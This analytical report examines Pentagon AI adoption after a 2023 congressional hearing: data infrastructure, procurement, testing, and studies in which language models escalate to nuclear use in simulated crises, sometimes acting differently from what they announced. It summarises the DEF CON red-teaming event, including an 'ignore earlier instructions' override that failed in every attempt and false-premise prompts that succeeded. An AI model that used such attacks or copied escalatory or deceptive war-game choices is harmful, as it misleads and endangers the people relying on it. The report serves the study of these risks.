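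The audit examined how data reaches Advana from the 387 non-financial systems. The CDAO had connected 78 of them without first agreeing who was responsible for what. It had no checks to confirm that data arrived complete and accurate, and it did not automatically tell system owners when a transfer failed. Officials said they had not thought the federal standard applied to every system, and also blamed staff shortages and turnover. The auditors made 12 recommendations, 10 of which were unresolved when the audit was published in May 2026. The audit found that the CDAO had limited means of knowing whether Advana's data was right, which is a serious weakness in a store meant to supply AI systems, though it did not show that the data was wrong.

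By then the Pentagon was already breaking up Advana. Defense One (2025) reported that the CDAO had paused Advana's development and planned to separate urgent military uses from slower business records. In January, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) divided the programme among three teams. One would build a War Data Platform to give AI applications standard access to data across the department. Another would work on passing a financial audit, and the third would handle the remaining applications, moving or dropping those that were not critical. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that some of Advana's many tools may not have served the whole department.

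The 2026 AI strategy also required Pentagon components to send data catalogues to the CDAO within 30 days, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. The public documents do not show how many complied, how much weapons-sensor data the new platform holds or how much of that data is labelled.

### Pathfinder projects

Wang's statement that no pathfinder project had begun since Maven is true only if the term is defined narrowly, because the military had started other AI work. Congress had for years required reports on the "National Mission Initiatives" of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor. Seven months before the hearing, Congress ordered new projects in data management and AI in *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1513* (2022). A July 2023 release on the Department of War website describes a series of experiments in digital command, the sixth of which was then under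 way. Wang himself cited Scale's work for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme. He could fairly say that none of these had become as prominent as Maven.

Six weeks after the hearing, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Like Wang's request, it had one military purpose and a deadline. The CDAO supported it with a testing area where companies could try their software on Pentagon data and scenarios. According to press reports, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline, far short of its target.

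Maven kept growing. In 2024 the software company Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which brings data and AI tools together for commanders. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. The ceiling limits spending and does not show how well the software works, but few AI projects have lasted as long or spread as widely.

The closest match to Wang's request came in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) announced seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, and Ender's Foundry works on simulation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" and report on them at least monthly, according to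 Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Deployment speed is the easiest thing to measure, but a project can deploy quickly without being useful. The strategy also names usage and operational impact as measures of success, but outsiders cannot judge either without published results.

### Buying and training

On procurement, Wang mostly wanted more of what already existed. He praised Tradewinds, the CDAO's marketplace for buying new technology, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial products into the military. His one-sentence written reply to Keating added no proposal. Martell said that by March 2024 Tradewinds had led to 65 contracts with companies new to defence work and 75 with small businesses (the two groups may overlap), and that many had taken only 30 to 60 days. The figures show that the Pentagon can sign contracts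 quickly when it uses the special authorities Congress has given it. They don't show how many of the products moved beyond a trial, the stage where defence technology often stalls.

Fast buying also depends on people who understand what they are buying. The 2017 minutes describe an air operations centre in Qatar where staff went back to a whiteboard because the software they had bought did not do the job. In another case in Qatar, one developer from the Pentagon's digital service took three days to fix a problem that a team had worked on for four months.

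The Pentagon has been directed to train its workforce in AI, but there is no public figure for how many people have learned to use it well. The 2023 law required a new council, led by the head of the CDAO, to run an education programme on data and AI for the whole department. A month later, the Defense Innovation Board found that the Pentagon was still not training its workforce or attracting new talent fast enough. The 2026 strategy gave components 60 days to produce AI workforce plans and promised special hiring, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*. The staff shortages in the Advana audit suggest that even the office leading the effort struggled to keep enough skilled people.

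Wang's premise that commercial models need military data is now partly out of date. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The CDAO (2026) later announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching policy documents, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. Ordinary office work evidently does not require a model trained on military data such as radar recordings, though recognising a disguised missile launcher still might.

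### Scale's interest in the answer

Scale stood to gain from almost everything Wang requested. It annotated data for the government, so a policy of labelling as much military data as possible would enlarge its market. It was working with DIU on a system for preparing the Robotic Combat Vehicle's data. It also sold Donovan, a platform that uses large language models to help officers analyse information and plan. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Wang called Donovan the first large language model on a classified US government network. His example of workforce training was an AI centre in St Louis where, he said, Scale had created more than 300 jobs. The repository law could also benefit Scale, because it opens the data to suitable companies to develop software for the Pentagon to buy.

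Later awards followed the same pattern. In March 2025 DIU gave Scale a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in planning military operations, with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril as partners. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. The award combined a new flagship project, a fast purchasing route and a product much like Donovan.

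Wang was open about this, describing Scale's government work in his opening statement, and Gallagher reminded the room that the Pentagon was his customer. A company that prepares military data is also well placed to see problems that outsiders miss, such as recordings that arrive unlabelled or not at all. The F-35 exchange and the Defense Innovation Board's study both support his account of the problem.

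They give less support to Wang's remedy, since neither shows that the Pentagon should label as much of its data as possible or that one central store would work better than connected ones. On those questions his commercial interest matters more, because he offered no estimate of what the labelling would cost or how much it would improve any particular system. He also told Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, that Scale generally worked with the Pentagon's "more forward-leaning groups", so he had seen least of the offices where adoption was slowest.

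## Reliability, testing and the risks raised at the hearing

When Patrick Ryan asked the witnesses how to make people across the department take data seriously, their answers showed that they disagreed about how much checking had to come before faster adoption.

Kitchen used the question to warn against perfectionism. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he urged Congress to approach such difficulties as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved". He said that guardrails mattered and that working carefully was part of seizing the opportunity, but that safeguards should not be a hurdle the military had to clear before it began. Mahmoudian, answering Ryan's next question, wanted safety research to proceed alongside research on new capabilities.

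The two positions are close for software that sorts maintenance records, because a mistake does little harm and engineers can correct it later. They are further apart for a weapon, where the first sign of a fault may be a death. Kitchen offered no rule for telling such cases apart, while Mahmoudian wanted to match oversight to risk. Under her rule, software can choose a film by itself, since a bad choice does no harm, but in lethal cases AI should supply information and people should decide.

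She told Gaetz that standard governance makes it easier to deploy AI widely, which was only partly right. A common procedure saves time, but if a person must approve every strike, the number of people available still limits how many strikes a drone swarm can carry out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated six months before the hearing, was less restrictive than her position. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban such weapons.

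Wang wanted to make test and evaluation a standard part of procurement, so that every programme using AI would have to show that it followed the ethical AI principles. Gaetz asked him to help the subcommittee understand the core principles of such testing. In a one-sentence written reply, Wang promised to work on a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework but named no principles. He did not say who would run the tests, how many errors would be acceptable or what would happen to a system that failed. Some of the ethical principles are also hard to test. Engineers can measure reliability as an error rate, but whether the Pentagon uses a system responsibly depends largely on the people in charge of it.

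### The risks that witnesses and members named

Kitchen's written statement was more worried than his advice to Ryan. Beyond the near-term threats of cyberattacks and disinformation, Kitchen described four long-term problems:

- AI will produce more knowledge than people can easily verify or interpret.
- It may reach correct conclusions in ways that nobody can explain.
- People who see it perform well may give it too much authority, even in situations its training data did not cover.
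- Weapons may identify and attack targets without direct human control.

The first three problems make the fourth harder to prevent. An officer who receives more analysis than he can read, with no explanation he can check, has little basis for overruling the system. He may then approve whatever it recommends, and a weapon nominally under human control would in practice select its own targets.

When Slotkin asked what the witnesses feared most, Kitchen named a more efficient enemy, especially in logistics. Wang named the PLA's investments and the deployment of AI without proper guardrails. When LaLota asked Mahmoudian about risks, she mentioned the danger of falling behind. Although Slotkin had asked for the worst case, nobody described an accidental war or a targeting error that killed large numbers of civilians.

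Andy Kim was concerned about proliferation. Only a few countries have built nuclear weapons, and he asked whether almost any country might be able to buy AI weapons. Wang agreed that AI would spread widely and pointed to Falcon 40B, a language model that the United Arab Emirates had released for anyone to download. Kitchen called the open release of models "instant proliferation". Both took some comfort from the idea that military uses need military data. That offers little protection against malicious code, which Kitchen considered the most acute threat from rogue groups, because hackers don't need military data to write it. He told Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, that the war in Ukraine had diverted many ransomware gangs and that AI would strengthen them when they returned.

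Kim also asked whether countries should work towards a treaty. Mahmoudian said she completely agreed, but she spoke only of working with allies, and a treaty without China would leave out the country that most worried the subcommittee. A treaty would also be difficult to verify, because a model is much easier to copy and hide than a missile.

Khanna wondered whether some military AI should require special clearance, as nuclear technology does. Wang answered that existing secrecy rules would protect models trained on classified data, and he was unsure whether the Pentagon needed further rules. The existing rules would not restrict the downloadable models that Kim had asked about.

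Other members worried about what China could obtain from the United States. McCormick feared that Chinese students would take AI expertise home. Kitchen cited CSET research indicating that most of them stayed in the West, and said he was more concerned about data that China bought or collected through TikTok. Gallagher asked about gaps in chip export controls, and Wang replied that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year.

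Gallagher also raised the public's fear of uncontrolled AI, mentioning the *Terminator* films, and asked whether the Pentagon's ethical principles could become the basis for rules shared with allies. Wang agreed and returned to test and evaluation. Testing can reveal that a system misbehaves, but people also need a way to stop it, which is the purpose of the principle that AI be governable.

Wang told Khanna that Musk's timeline for artificial general intelligence was a distraction and that current systems had trouble even with basic maths. Kitchen and Mahmoudian both called the forecast "aspirational", but Mahmoudian wanted research on safeguards to begin anyway. Wang was right that the Pentagon did not need a date for general AI to start testing the systems it already had, but his example is out of date because models have since become very good at mathematics. Kitchen also observed that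 models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody trained them to have. Whatever the timeline, testers therefore cannot assume that a model will do only what its developer intended.

Musk had also argued that China was on "Team Humanity". As Gaetz explained it, Musk believed that Chinese leaders saw an AI takeover of government as a threat to themselves as well as to the United States, which gave the two countries a reason to cooperate. Wang sided with Gallagher and again cited China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. That use is a good reason to distrust the Chinese government's intentions, but it does not answer Musk's argument, because a government can use AI for repression and still fear losing control of it.

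### What the first public tests found

Wang told the subcommittee that the administration had embraced testing, and cited a red-teaming event, in which participants deliberately try to make a system fail. It was held the following month at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) of the White House described it as the first public event of its kind. Scale built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

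Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight language models. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations they thought had succeeded, and the organisers accepted 2,702, about 15% of all conversations. The accepted conversations were 42% of those submitted, although the slides give 45%.

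Participants found it much easier to make the models state falsehoods than endorse abuses. Organisers accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked much better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the model accepted this false claim.

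The same weakness could matter in a military headquarters, where an analyst who asks why an enemy brigade has moved north may receive a fluent explanation of a move that never happened. The results are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because none of the 21 tasks was military, and participants were trying to cause failures and chose which conversations to submit. They also do not show which companies' models were safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' warning that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection.

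In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to develop tests for military use. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024) compares the method with testing image recognition, where engineers count the software's errors on labelled pictures held back from training. Language is harder to test because a question can have several good answers and a small change of wording can alter the meaning. Scale therefore planned to have Pentagon staff help write questions and ideal answers, and to put these through several layers of review until each answer was as good as one expected from someone in the military.

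The results would go into model cards, short documents describing what each model is suited to and how well it performs. Eventually, a model would warn officials when they used it outside the areas where it had been tested. The warnings would address Kitchen's worry about misplaced authority if they worked and people heeded them. The article describes plans, and the announcement came from Scale, so neither is evidence that the framework made any system more reliable.

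Scale also had commercial ties to the companies whose models it might test. In December 2023 Wang wrote that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic used its services to refine or test their models. A year after the CDAO contract, Scale won the Thunderforge award and became a supplier itself. The Washington Times (2025) presented the move from testing to supplying as a sign of the new administration's priorities. It noted that Vice President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that the United States was focused on "AI opportunity" over "AI safety". A company can do both jobs honestly, but the Pentagon would have good reason to want someone else to test Scale's own products.

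In May 2024, the CDAO published its own frameworks, which divide testing into four areas: the model, its use by people, its integration with other systems, and its performance in operations (CDAO, 2024). A question-and-answer test mainly covers the model itself. A model could pass that test and still fail in the field because the network is slow or a tired operator misreads the screen.

### War games with language models

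Wang told Gaetz that Scale's Donovan platform was already in use in military planning exercises. Researchers outside the Pentagon have since tested how language models behave when they make or recommend decisions in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight fictional countries, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of the instructions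 probably affected the results. The models are also long out of date, and one had not received the safety training usual in commercial products.

The problem persisted in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model appears to have played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so a different outcome in one of them would change its percentage by about seven points.

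None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring three times in the models' records. In two of those cases, the game's simulated accidents had turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

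Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which they asked models for advice instead of putting them in command. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied them to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times, shuffling the possible answers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collaborated on the study with Scale, which employed four of the seven researchers. The researchers released the questions and responses so others can check the results.

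In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The combined rate of threats and use averaged 31% across models when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate.

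Inconsistency is the more serious finding for a military buyer. A model gave the same answer on all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A buyer who asked each question only once would miss this. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

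Part of the apparent disagreement between the two 2026 studies about how readily models use nuclear weapons comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted as nuclear if it included even one tactical strike. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap could come from an opponent that keeps escalating, deadlines, the range of available actions or the different models.

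Neither study shows what would happen in a real headquarters. Payne's games always produced a winner, whereas governments in a crisis may be content with a draw. Jensen and colleagues made models choose from fixed answers. When a small follow-up let the models reject all of them, they did so in 19% of crisis responses, often proposing a mixture such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts for comparison, though they cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

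The experiments show that safety training does not ensure restraint and that changes in a scenario can alter a model's recommendation. They don't show whether officers would follow bad advice, which was Kitchen's concern about authority. To find out, researchers would have to test officers and software together, using the same documents, instructions and tools as the real system.

Jensen and colleagues also came closer to answering Gaetz than Wang had. They recommend repeating each test, shuffling the answers, varying the country involved, testing different kinds of decision separately and reporting refusals. These principles are practical, though they apply to a narrow set of questions with no agreed right answer.

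### Testing, limits on use and talks with China since 2023

The Pentagon has since reduced its independent testing staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The military services still test what they buy, but the order weakened oversight of those tests by an office with no stake in a programme's success, at a time when the Pentagon was buying more AI.

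In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its model, a question no member had asked at the hearing. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a contractor should not decide what the military may do. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

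Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable. Tests could help settle that question, but they cannot settle who should set the limits. The Pentagon, unlike a company, answers to elected officials, but a company may know more about how its model fails. Mahmoudian's rule that people should make lethal decisions would have supported Anthropic's limit on weapons, but it would not have settled whether that limit belonged in law, Pentagon policy or a contract.

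Talks with China have produced statements about human control but few details. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement was missing from the written statements released after the talks.

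The statements give some support to Musk's view that both governments have an interest in keeping control of AI. They are weak evidence that either will accept limits on its weapons, because neither has said publicly what counts as human involvement or how the other could check it. Bessent's description, for example, might cover an officer who spends a few seconds approving an AI-generated list of targets.
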